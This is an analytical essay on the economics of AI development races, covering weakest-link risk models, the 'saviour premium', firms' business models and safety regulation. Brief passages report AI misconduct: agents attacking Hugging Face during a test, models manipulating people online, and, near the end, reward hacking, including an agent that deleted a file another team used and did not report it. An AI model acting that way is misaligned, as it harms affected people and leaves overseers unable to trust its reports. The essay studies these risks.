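Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies firms that develop versions of the same risky technology. Each firm chooses its recklessness, $x$, which is how much its AI may do on its own. A more reckless firm has a stronger product, but if any firm's recklessness reaches a certain threshold, the technology causes a catastrophe for every firm. The threshold is unknown and the same for all firms. If $F(x)$ is the probability that it lies at $x$ or below, the chance of catastrophe is $F(x_{\max})$, where $x_{\max}$ is the highest level that any firm chooses. This is weakest-link risk, meaning that the risk depends only on the least careful firm.

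The firms differ in $v$, the prize divided by the stake a firm keeps if it loses. At $v = 4$, the prize is four times that stake. Polborn illustrates the lowest possible value, $v = 0$, with Arthur Compton, a leader of the atomic bomb project. Compton recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending mankind by setting the atmosphere on fire. He later put the highest acceptable risk at about three in a million, which implies a $v$ slightly above zero.

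Measured in multiples of its retained stake, firm $i$'s expected payoff is

$$U_i = [1 - F(x_{\max})]\,(1 + v_i\, p_i)$$

The chance of winning, $p_i$, follows the ratio formula with decisiveness $a$, and recklessness takes the place of effort.

The first part of Polborn's main result is that all firms choose the same level of recklessness in equilibrium, provided they do not choose at random. To see why, suppose one firm is more careful than another. If it loosens its restrictions slightly, it is still not the most reckless firm, so the chance of catastrophe does not change, but its product becomes stronger and its chance of winning rises. It keeps gaining from looser restrictions until it matches the most reckless firm.

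The other part is that the firm with the largest $v$ determines which common levels can last. Suppose all $N$ firms choose $x$. A firm that became more careful alone would lose ground without reducing the danger, so the only tempting change is to a higher level $y$. Let $S(x) = 1 - F(x)$ be the chance of survival, and let $q$ be the firm's chance of winning after the change. The firm stays at $x$ if

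$$S(x)\left(1 + \frac{v}{N}\right) \ge S(y)\,(1 + vq)$$

which rearranges to

$$S(x) - S(y) \ge v\left[q\,S(y) - \frac{S(x)}{N}\right]$$

The left-hand side is the drop in the chance of survival that the change would cause. The bracket is the increase in the chance of both surviving and winning. Neither depends on which firm makes the change. If the bracket is positive, the condition is hardest to meet for the firm with the largest $v$, and if it is not positive, no firm gains by moving. So if the firm with the largest $v$ would not gain by leaving $x$, no other firm would either.

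For a small change, the condition becomes

$$\frac{x F'(x)}{1 - F(x)} \ge a\,\frac{v(N-1)}{N(N+v)}$$

where $v$ now belongs to the most eager firm. The left-hand side is the percentage of its survival chance that a firm gives up by becoming 1% more reckless. The right-hand side is the percentage by which its better odds of winning raise its payoff.

### Why the careful firm follows

For two firms with $a = 2$ and $F(x) = x$, recklessness equals the chance of catastrophe, and the condition is $x/(1-x) \ge v/(2+v)$. If both firms value the prize at 1, the right-hand side is one third, and the safest equilibrium carries a 25% risk. If one firm values it at 4 and the other still values it at 1, the right-hand side is two thirds, and the safest equilibrium carries a 40% risk. The risk would be the same if both firms valued the prize at 4, so the careful firm's caution does not reduce it.

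The payoffs show how the careful firm gets drawn along:

| Careful firm's level ($v=1$) | Eager firm's level ($v=4$) | Chance of catastrophe | Careful firm's payoff | Eager firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.13 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 34% | 34% | 0.89 | 2.37 |
| 34% | 34% | 34% | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| 25% | 40% | 40% | 0.77 | 2.33 |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.90 | 1.80 |

Starting from a 25% risk, the eager firm does best by moving to 34%. The careful firm now faces a 34% risk whether it follows or not, and following raises its payoff from 0.89 to 0.99. Once it follows, the eager firm has a reason to move again. The process stops at 40%, where the eager firm would lose more from a further drop in its chance of survival than it would gain from a better chance of winning.

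Both firms, including the eager one, are now worse off than they were at 25%. Being equally reckless leaves their odds of winning even, so both would prefer no risk at all, and the entire 40% risk comes from competition.

Even this figure is optimistic, because every level above 40% is also an equilibrium. If both firms are at 60%, neither can make the world safer by easing off alone. Polborn focuses on the safest equilibrium, following an argument by the economist Jack Hirshleifer that players in weakest-link games naturally settle on the best one. If the firms choose one after the other, only the safest equilibrium remains.

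A small prize does not guarantee safety either. If both firms value winning at a tenth of their retained stake, the formula gives a risk of 7% when $a = 3$ but 42% when $a = 30$. The risk is higher at $a = 30$ because a slight advantage nearly always decides the race, which makes a large risk worth taking even for a small prize.

The careful firm copies its rival because being reckless has no direct cost. Polborn also considers a version in which firms pay for the dangerous activity, as they do for computing power. A firm that values the prize much less than its rivals may then do far less of it than they do. This saves the firm money, but the most eager firm still determines the risk.

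### When only the winner's safety counts

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the losers' precautions have no effect on safety because, as Polborn points out, the model assumes that all other teams stop work once one has succeeded. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a similar race, in which the danger comes from the AI that exists when the race ends. It also suggests that a firm might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because coming first may bring only a modest advantage, or because a disaster may damage an economy on which all the firms depend.

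An invented example shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose a careful firm's AI would cause a disaster 10% of the time and its only rival's AI 40% of the time. If the careful firm enters the race, it wins half the time. In the last column, its entry makes the rival hurry and raises the rival's risk to 50%.

| Source of the risk | Careful firm stays out | It enters and the rival does not react | It enters and the rival hurries |
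|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winner's AI | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| The least careful firm's AI | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Any firm's AI, independently | 40% | 46% | 55% |

If only the winner's AI matters, entry lowers the risk unless it pushes the rival's own risk above 70%. Under weakest-link risk, entry cannot help unless it makes the rival more careful. If each firm's systems can cause a disaster independently, even a careful entrant adds some danger.

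Gan's model resembles the last row because the firms' hazards add up. A firm that slows down still makes its own systems safer, so it has a reason to hold back even if its rivals do not. When three firms are level, the hurdle is 4.5% a month for a firm whose prize equals its retained stake and 8.3% for a firm whose prize is three times its retained stake.

Recent accidents fit the last two rows better than the first. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The attack did not depend on OpenAI winning the race. Amodei warns that a more capable swarm with similar aims could have caused catastrophic damage, and says every company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

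The winner-only assumption fits a different kind of danger, in which the first sufficiently powerful AI can stop every competing project. In an intermediate case, a careful leader could limit the damage that a careless laggard does, so the least careful firm would no longer determine the outcome alone. This could happen if, as Amodei (2026) suggests in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, carefully built AI turns out to be among the best defences against AI built carelessly.

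### The argument for a careful firm to race

A firm that fears a catastrophe might still decide to join the race. The argument that it should do so has four premises:

1. Other firms will race anyway.
2. This firm is safer than they are.
3. Its entry does not speed them up.
4. It will spend its lead on safety.

If all four premises are true and only the winner's AI matters, the careful firm lowers the risk by competing, as in the first row of the table. Under weakest-link risk, the four premises are not enough to support that conclusion, because the firm would also have to make its least careful rival safer, for instance by sharing what it learns while it is ahead.

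Anthropic's own case relies heavily on influencing its rivals. Amodei writes that the company could make the industry less risky overall than it would be without Anthropic. Other companies could adopt its published safety techniques, and responsible practices would attract talented people, which would push competitors to match them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

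Influence of this kind would help even under weakest-link risk if it reached the least careful firm. The evidence for it is mostly Amodei's own account, although at least one critic, CA23 (2026), grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But Amodei also says that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead accelerates the field. A firm that wants to influence its rivals therefore has a reason to race them.

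Critics think racing has become Anthropic's main activity. In November 2026, a coalition of scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders signed a statement accusing Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. The statement appears in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

The belief that others will race anyway is partly a belief about how they respond to one's own actions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. This would not matter in a prisoner's dilemma. But mutual restraint is also an equilibrium in the more dangerous version of the RAND game, so the belief can be self-fulfilling, with each side accelerating because it expects the other to.

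Fatalism inside a company can have the same effect. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Time magazine that colleagues had accepted the race as a fact and focused on making their own work as safe as possible.

Amodei counts authoritarian states among the rivals that will race anyway, and he considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees on behalf of the AI Futures Project. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. He and Amodei disagree about whether China's pace depends on what American companies do.

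A promise to spend a lead on safety does little good if the lead is short. CA23 interprets Anthropic's strategy as racing to build the most capable AI it can control, then using up its lead on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. CA23 argues that, on current evidence, the lead would probably be less than a month. In Gan's calibration, if three firms are developing AI at the racing pace and one of them takes an extra month, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 74.3%.

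A firm must also be willing to give up its lead when the time comes, even though it is then closest to winning. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he also disclosed a delay in training. These are signs of willingness, but a firm can give up part of its lead more easily than it can give up first place.

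### Two firms that each think they are safer

A firm's belief that it is the safest can speed up a race, even when every firm sincerely believes this of itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two developers, either of which can deploy AGI first. The first to deploy pays a cost $I$ and gains $V$ if its system is safe, while the other gains nothing. Both lose $D$ if the first deployer's system is unsafe, and the safety of the other developer's system does not affect the outcome.

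Let $\pi_{\text{self}}$ be the probability that a firm assigns to its own system being safe, and $\pi_{\text{rival}}$ the probability it assigns to its rival's. (Here $\pi$ is a probability of safety and has nothing to do with Gan's prize share.) Deploying first is worth $\pi_{\text{self}}V - (1-\pi_{\text{self}})D - I$ to the firm. If the rival deploys first, the firm expects $-(1-\pi_{\text{rival}})D$. The advantage of going first is the difference:

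$$\pi_{\text{self}}V - I + D(\pi_{\text{self}} - \pi_{\text{rival}})$$

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium, which is the harm a firm believes it prevents by beating a less careful rival.

If the firm thinks both systems are equally safe, the premium is zero and $D$ drops out of the formula. Suppose $V = 20$, $D = 100$, $I = 10$ and both systems are 80% safe. Going first has an expected payoff of $-14$ and going second $-20$, so the firm deploys although it expects a loss. Wioletta Dziuda, an economist who co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, gives a similar explanation in an article from her university. She says a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they were in the market, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026).

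If each firm believes that its own system is 80% safe and the other's is 70% safe, the premium is $100 \times 0.1 = 10$ for both, and the advantage of going first rises from 6 to 16. Both firms have the same reason to hurry, even though they cannot both be right about which is safer. A firm that would deploy first without the premium only if AGI were worth at least 12.5 to it will now do so if AGI has any positive value.

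In Tan's model, the premium grows with $D$, so the firm that fears a catastrophe most may hurry most. But in Polborn's model, greater fear lowers $v$, which makes the equilibrium safer if the most eager firm is the one that becomes more afraid. Polborn's firms agree about the danger but differ in how much they want to win, while Tan's firms disagree about whose AI is more dangerous.

Tan finds this kind of reasoning in public statements by three chief executives. Amodei has argued that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk founded xAI to counter what he saw as misaligned competitors, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has presented democratic, American-led AGI as the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. But Amodei's statement is about influence and Altman's is mainly about countries, so the three statements do not show that each man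 considers his own company the safest.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, rejects this reasoning in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He writes that each American company believes it must win the race because only it will deploy AI morally, but that no company is prepared to build AI safely, and neither is the United States or China. He also argues that safety work inside the companies does not slow the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship.

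Bengio's reply is about how safe the companies are, but the premium depends only on the difference in safety between them. If one firm's system were 20% safe and its rival's 10%, the premium would still be 10 percentage points. A firm could therefore agree with Bengio that nobody is ready and still want to go first. His reply is strongest against the assumption that some firm is about to deploy.

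Tan explicitly takes the rival's acceleration as given, so the formula compares going first with going second and leaves out the possibility that both firms wait. In the same model, safety improves with time spent on research. Suppose the two firms in the first example waited until both systems were 90% safe and then had even chances of going first. Each firm's expected payoff would be $-6$ instead of $-14$. But neither can count on this outcome unless it trusts the other to wait, which is hard for a firm that thinks its rival is careless.

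There is some evidence about which company is safer, but it is hard to interpret. CA23 considers Anthropic's models obviously better behaved than OpenAI's in everyday ways. But Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. He adds that its models have manipulated people on the internet, and that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety. A firm's accident record is also a poor guide to how it would handle much more powerful systems.

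### What another firm does to the race

Few people, even at Anthropic, defend the claim that a careful firm's entry leaves its rivals' speed unchanged, since Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field. Shaya Zarkesh, who led the company's internal research infrastructure team, went further, writing in December 2026 that Anthropic's belief in its own trustworthiness had sped up the race and made cooperation harder (Faisal, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*). Nobody can observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic, so the evidence comes mainly from models.

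The models give opposite predictions about the effect of adding firms. In Gan's calibration, the hurdle for accepting another month rises from 5.0% with two firms to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. The share of computing power that firms devote to research rises from 11% to 50% and then to 95%, the most the model allows. Polborn claims that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more reduces recklessness.

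| Number of firms | Gan: hurdle (% a month) | Gan: chance of catastrophe | Polborn's formula, prize valued at 1 | Polborn's formula, prize valued at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 53% | 25% | 40% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 75% | 25% | 43% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 81% | 23% | 43% |

The last two columns use $a = 2$ and $F(x) = x$, as before.

Polborn's claim holds only for some values of $v$. According to his formula, going from $N$ firms to $N+1$ makes the race more reckless whenever the most eager firm's $v$ is above $N^2 - N - 1$. That limit is 1 for the step from two firms to three, so two rivals are worse than three only if the prize is worth less than the retained stake. At $v = 4$, the risk is highest with three firms, at 43% compared with 40% for two.

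Polborn considers the condition mild. A person with $v = 1$ would accept a fair coin toss between winning the prize and a catastrophe, and almost everyone would refuse that bet if the catastrophe were human extinction. But Polborn also wants the model to cover lesser disasters, such as the sudden loss of most traditional jobs, and a start-up with little to lose might well accept such a bet. In Gan's calibration, the prize is three times the retained stake.

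The two models are closer than they look. Apart from the measure of decisiveness, the contest gives a firm exactly the same incentive in both:

$$\frac{v(N-1)}{N(N+v)}$$

At $v = 3$ this equals 0.30 for two firms, 0.33 for three and 0.32 for four, so the incentive hardly changes with the number of firms. Gan's hurdle doubles because each firm carries only $1/N$ of the industry's hazard, whereas in Polborn's model a firm that moves ahead raises the whole risk, however many other firms there are.

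Gan also tries a version in which every new firm adds the same amount of hazard. The pressure from the contest then peaks at three firms, as it does in Polborn's formula when $v$ is between 1 and 5. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one firm to five, because more firms are running dangerous systems.

In both models, risk rises by far the most when a second firm joins a single developer, which seriously weakens the argument that a careful firm should race. In Polborn's example, a single developer takes no risk because it has nobody to beat, even if it values the prize at 4. If a firm that values the prize at only 1 enters, the risk rises to 40%. If the same firm instead joined two rivals that both value the prize at 4, the risk would rise only from 40% to 43%.

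How a new firm weighs winning against catastrophe can matter more than the number of firms. If the third firm in a race with two careful ones values the prize at 4, the risk rises from 25% to 43%.

Errors of judgement are another reason to worry about having more firms. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for an action to happen too often when several people can each take it alone, because the most optimistic of them goes ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that AI development may suffer from it, with the least cautious actor determining the outcome. If each firm has an independent 20% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 36% with two firms and 59% with four. The firms in Polborn's model share the same estimate of the danger, so his result leaves out this effect.

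### Dividing an industry and adding a public project

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study what happens when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, whereas in Gan's experiment every new firm brings its own computing power. They find that dividing the industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does. Polborn, one of the three economists, has now reached opposite conclusions about the number of firms in two models. In the 2025 model, the only downside of safety for a firm is that it weakens the firm in the contest. In the 2026 model, safety also takes scarce resources away from speed.

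Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but their effect on safety depends on how many firms there are. In a market with few firms, they can make AGI safer, because the firms spend part of them on safety. Beyond the critical market size, where firms race at an expected loss, extra resources make AGI less safe. Dziuda therefore suggests that a government might limit the number of competitors and support those that remain.

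A new entrant with different aims can also make the race safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that cautious public entry, a government-backed project that puts safety before speed, can improve welfare in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, the project offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to be more careful. Firms may take more care because losing to a safe public project is less frightening than losing to a reckless company, so they have less reason to cut corners to avoid losing.

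This works best when the first AGI determines the outcome. Under weakest-link risk, a cautious project that refuses to match its rivals' recklessness falls behind them without reducing the danger. It could still help by developing safety methods that the private firms adopt, as Amodei hopes Anthropic can do. Unlike Anthropic, a public project does not need customers to survive.

Bengio's organisation LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, comes close to this model. In October 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work. Bengio writes that LawZero answers to no shareholders and is running its own race. He says it lacks time and people, so he asks safety-minded researchers to leave the frontier companies, though he acknowledges that those who stay have access to far more information and resources than outsiders.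 If the most careful people left and the companies kept their pace, LawZero would gain staff, but the companies' systems might become more dangerous.

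## How a firm's sources of income change its reasons to hurry

Unlike LawZero, a nonprofit, most AI developers have to earn money for their owners. Some sell models, advertising or chips, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power, and others depend on government money. A firm with a profitable business outside the race has a reason to be patient, unless a rival's AI would destroy that business.

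### What each kind of firm has at stake

Anthropic, which depends on model sales, had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier, and a net loss of $23.29 billion, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic, üçüncü çeyrekte yaklaşık 17 milyar dolar gelir elde etti* (2026). A net loss can include changes in the accounting value of a company's securities, so it may be much larger than the cash the company used. But Anthropic also returned to an operating loss, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

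Anthropic has purchase and lease commitments of $895.4 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Estimated payments for computing power add another $150 billion to $175 billion. Such commitments make it expensive to fall behind, because a firm that slows its research still has to pay for the computing power it has ordered, and it may struggle to find customers for that computing power if its models are no longer among the best.

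The diversified companies had large businesses before the AI race began. According to its annual report, Google's parent company Alphabet earned about $265 billion of its $350 billion in 2024 revenue from advertising. Amazon's cloud business brought in 58% of the company's operating profit that year. Nvidia made 88% of its revenue from data-centre products in the financial year that ended in January 2025.

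The table shows how each source of income probably affects a firm's position in the race. The entries are inferences from how the businesses work, and nobody has measured these effects.

| Main income | Prize | Retained stake | Decisiveness | Cost of a safety failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model sales | Most of the company's value | Small | Lower if customers can easily switch to a later model | Lost customers, up to the value of the company |
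| Advertising | A new business, and perhaps the survival of the old one | Large while people keep using the old products | Lower, because a late model still reaches billions of existing users | Can spread to the old business |
| Cloud services | Profit on the firm's own models | Large, and larger when rivals' models sell well | Low, because rivals rent computing power too | Can drive away customers who never used the model |
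| Chips | Small | Very large, because every competitor needs chips | Low | Mostly indirect, through weaker demand or new regulation |
| State support | Military or political advantage | Depends on whether the government would go on paying a loser | High if the government thinks first place is permanent | Political, with citizens bearing the damage |

The decisiveness column is the least certain. If customers can switch models in an afternoon, a small lead brings in a lot of revenue today, but the first firm to reach AGI might also soon lose its customers to the second. Gan mentions such switching as a reason arriving first may help a firm without settling who leads the market.

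The last column depends partly on a company's size. If a company causes more damage than it is worth, it cannot pay for all of it, and its victims bear the rest. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. If an accident causes $50 billion of damage, a start-up worth $10 billion can lose at most a fifth of that. A company worth $1 trillion could have to pay for all of it, and might also lose customers in unrelated businesses.

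CNBC reported in December 2022 that Google's managers had told staff the company had to be more careful with chatbots than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose. Two months later, Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard turned out to contain a factual error. The error was harmless, and investors may have worried less about it than about Google losing its search business to a rival.

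### What an earlier arrival is worth

In Gan's payoff, arriving a month earlier raises what firm $n$ can expect to receive by this proportion, before counting the extra danger:

$$r_n + \kappa(1-p_n)\,\frac{\Pi_n p_n}{\Pi_n p_n + B_n}$$

The first term comes from discounting and the second from better odds of winning the prize. The figures below extend Gan's calibration by giving one firm at a time its own prize and retained stake while holding its two rivals fixed. The three firms are level, so each wins with probability 1/3.

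| The firm's position | Gain from better odds | Total gain from a month | Hurdle for accepting a month's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retained stake | 5.0% | 5.25% | 15.8% |
| Prize three times the stake (Gan's firms) | 2.5% | 2.75% | 8.3% |
| Prize equal to the stake | 1.25% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Stake three times the prize | 0.5% | 0.75% | 2.3% |

The hurdle is three times the total gain because the firm's own systems create only a third of the industry's hazard. A firm with no retained stake therefore has ten times as much to gain from better odds as one whose existing business is worth three times the prize.

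The effect on speed would be large. In Gan's calibration, a month of delay is never worth 15.8%, so a firm with nothing to fall back on would put the maximum 95% of its computing power into research. The firm in the bottom row would put in less than 3%. It would then arrive much later than its rivals and be less likely to win, which would reduce the pressure to hurry.

A firm that depends on its next funding round may be impatient, but a discount rate of 12% a year instead of 3% would raise the gain from finishing a month sooner by only 0.75 percentage points.

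Shares in a rival work like a retained stake. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, so they would get something if Anthropic won. Suppose a firm with no other stake owned a tenth of whatever each rival might win. Its gain from better odds would fall from 5.0% to 3.75%, because winning would add only nine tenths of the prize and the firm would keep one tenth if it lost.

Gan also calculates the effect of changing the mix across the whole industry. If the prize equals the retained stake at all three firms, they put 8.4% of their computing power into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 49% instead of 75%. If the prize is nine times the stake, research rises to the 95% limit and the risk to 81%. An industry of diversified firms would therefore be a good deal safer than an industry of start-ups. A single diversified firm among start-ups makes less difference, for the same reason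 that unilateral restraint does.

The levels in these calculations are less reliable than the comparisons between firms, because Gan's assumed research share determines only the product of $\kappa$ and the prize's share of the industry's value. If the prize made up a quarter of that value instead of half, $\kappa$ would have to be 0.15 to produce the same speed. All the table's gains from better odds would then double, but the firm with no retained stake would still have ten times as much to gain as the firm in the bottom row.

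The bottom row describes Google poorly. Alphabet has one of the largest existing businesses of any AI developer, yet Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists three Gemini 4 models dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. Either Google's managers value the prize very highly, or they do not count on keeping the advertising business if a rival wins.

### When AI destroys the old business

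A business counts as a retained stake only if it would survive a rival's victory. Anything the firm would keep only by winning is part of the prize. For example, if people ask another company's AI assistant instead of using a search engine, Google loses the advertising it would have shown them.

Suppose a firm has an old business worth three times the new market it is competing for. If a rival wins, the firm loses a fraction $d$ of the old business. With a new market worth 1, the prize is $1 + 3d$ and the retained stake is $3(1-d)$. With the same three level firms as before, the gain from better odds is:

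| Share of the old business lost if a rival wins | Prize | Retained stake | Gain from better odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.5% |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2 | 1.25% |
| 2/3 | 3 | 1 | 2.5% |
| All | 4 | 0 | 5.0% |

A company that expects to lose two thirds of its old business has as much reason to hurry as Gan's typical firm. If it expects to lose everything, it has as much reason as a start-up, and more money to spend. The caution that comes with a large existing business therefore depends on how much of that business the managers expect to keep, which the annual report cannot show.

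A rival's victory in the AI race threatens some diversified companies more than others. An advertising company is exposed because an AI assistant can take over its contact with users. A cloud or chip company is safer because any winner will need computing power, but it could lose business if the winner designs its own chips or builds its own data centres.

A chip company with a large retained stake has little reason to win the race itself, but it sells more chips when other firms race, so it does not necessarily want the industry to slow down. Some chip companies give models away to sell more chips.

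### The replacement effect and the case for pre-emption

Economists have long disagreed about whether an established firm or a newcomer has more reason to innovate. Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, showed that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a firm in a competitive industry does, because the invention replaces profits the monopolist already earns. Under this replacement effect, if an old business is worth 60 and a new technology would create one worth 100, the owner of the old business gains 40 by introducing the technology, while a newcomer would gain 100.

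Arrow's monopolist does not have to worry that another firm will introduce the technology first. In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery (1982) add a newcomer that can buy or develop the same invention. If the newcomer gets it, the two firms compete on price, and the newcomer's business is worth 50 and the old firm's 20. The newcomer would therefore pay up to 50 for the invention, while the old firm would pay up to 80 to keep its business worth 100 instead of 20. The old firm would pay more because a monopoly earns more than two competing firms earn together. It may buy the invention just to keep it from the newcomer, and never use it.

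Jennifer Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983) drops the assumption that spending enough money guarantees the invention. An established firm and a newcomer both do research, and neither knows when it will succeed. The established firm keeps earning its existing profits until one of them does. Suppose these profits are 1 a month, each firm succeeds at a rate of 5% a month, and the winner takes a market worth 100 while the loser gets nothing. Leaving aside discounting and the cost of research, each firm can expect 50 from its even chance of winning. The established firm can expect another 10 in profits during the race, which lasts ten months on average. Succeeding immediately would therefore add 50 to the newcomer's expected earnings but only 40 to the established firm's, so the newcomer tries harder.

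With the same invented numbers, an immediate success is worth:

| Situation | To the old firm | To the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else can introduce the technology | 40 | 100 |
| Money guarantees success, and a newcomer would share the market | 80 | 50 |
| Money guarantees success, and the winner takes the whole market | 100 | 100 |
| Success is uncertain, and a newcomer would share the market | 30 | 25 |
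| Success is uncertain, and the winner takes the whole market | 40 | 50 |

Uncertainty gives a newcomer more reason to hurry than an incumbent only if the invention is also drastic, meaning that it leaves the loser with little or nothing. If AGI is hard to predict and would win its developer a whole market, Reinganum's argument fits it best, and companies such as Anthropic have more reason to hurry than Google does. A better search assistant is closer to Gilbert and Newbery's case, because Google knows roughly how to build one and would lose advertising revenue if a competitor's were better.

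Gan's payoff leaves out the replacement effect because it doesn't include what a firm earns before arrival. If a firm earns a profit of $m$ in an extra month before arrival and can expect $W = \Pi p + B$ afterwards, the gain from arriving a month earlier falls by $m/W$. For a firm with no retained stake whose monthly profit is 1% of $W$, that gain drops from 5.25% to 4.25%. If the firm loses the same amount each month, the gain rises to 6.25%. Anthropic's operating loss raises its gain from arriving earlier for now, although a slower firm could save some of the research spending that causes the loss.

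Slowing down also frees computing power for customers. In Gan's calibration, a racing firm that cut research from 50% to 25% of its computing power could raise the share for customers from 45% to 70%, an increase of more than half. If customers were waiting, the extra income would be a good reason to slow down. But customers may leave if rivals' models improve in the meantime, and the firm would then be unable to sell the computing power it had freed.

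### Who pays for safety along the chain

A company that depends on model sales often sells to other companies, which adapt the model for hospitals, law firms or banks. The seller and the buyer then have to share the cost of making the product safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a generalist that develops general-purpose technology and a specialist that adapts it for one purpose. The generalist moves first and chooses how much performance and safety to build in. The specialist can add more of both, and the two divide the revenue.

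In the basic example, each unit of performance or safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the companies split equally. Adding an amount $x$ of either quality costs a company $x^2$. Each company therefore adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. That happens when $2x = 1/2$, so each adds 0.25 and the product's safety is 0.5.

A single company that did both jobs and kept all the revenue would add 0.5 at each stage, for a total of 1. Two separate companies each invest too little because half the benefit goes to the other. By this reasoning, a developer that puts its models into its own products, as Google does with search, has more reason to invest in safety than one that sells through specialists.

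Suppose a regulator requires the finished product to have a safety of at least 0.4 but places no requirement on the generalist. This rule makes the product less safe, because the companies already reach 0.5 without it and the generalist can now stop paying for safety. The specialist must then bring the product up to 0.4 by itself or leave the market. The generalist's share of the revenue from safety falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it saves a cost of 0.0625, so its profit rises.

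The generalist earns 0.1875 from safety without a rule, and half of the required level if it contributes nothing. It therefore stops contributing once the required level is above 0.375. Any rule between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety in this example:

| Required safety | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Product's safety | Generalist's gain from safety | Specialist's gain from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
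| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the product | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 for the product | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the product | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the third row, the specialist loses money on safety but stays in business because it earns 0.19 from performance. The rule works, although the specialist pays the whole cost. Above 0.75, the specialist would leave the market unless the generalist helped.

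In the last row, both companies earn more than they did without regulation, even though the rules only remove options. Without rules, the generalist will not add 0.5, because the specialist would then add just 0.25 and take half of the benefit. The specialist could promise to add more, but it moves last and would have no reason to keep the promise. Rules that bind both companies solve this problem.

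Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs are quadratic, as they are here, and both companies would invest in both qualities without regulation, some weak rule on the specialist backfires. To backfire, the rule has to be set slightly below a level that the market already reaches. Negotiating how to share the revenue does not prevent this, but a rule that applies only to the generalist never backfires. The difference matters for laws such as Colorado's AI Act and the EU AI Act, which assign different duties to companies that build AI models and companies that deploy them.

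The model covers safety that customers will pay for but leaves out harm to outsiders, which is most of the danger in an AI race. It has only one generalist, so that firm does not use the money it saves on safety to beat a rival. It also assumes that specialists can only make a product safer, although Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards. If generalists competed, a weak rule for specialists might do more harm than it does in this model, because each generalist could spend its savings on speed.

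### Cheating rates and business models

Public data on how firms balance speed and safety are scarce, but in December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, launched a tracker that compares how firms' products behave. Its first results cover reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a flaw in how people score its work instead of doing the task. The tracker gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

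| Company | Main income | Cheating rates |
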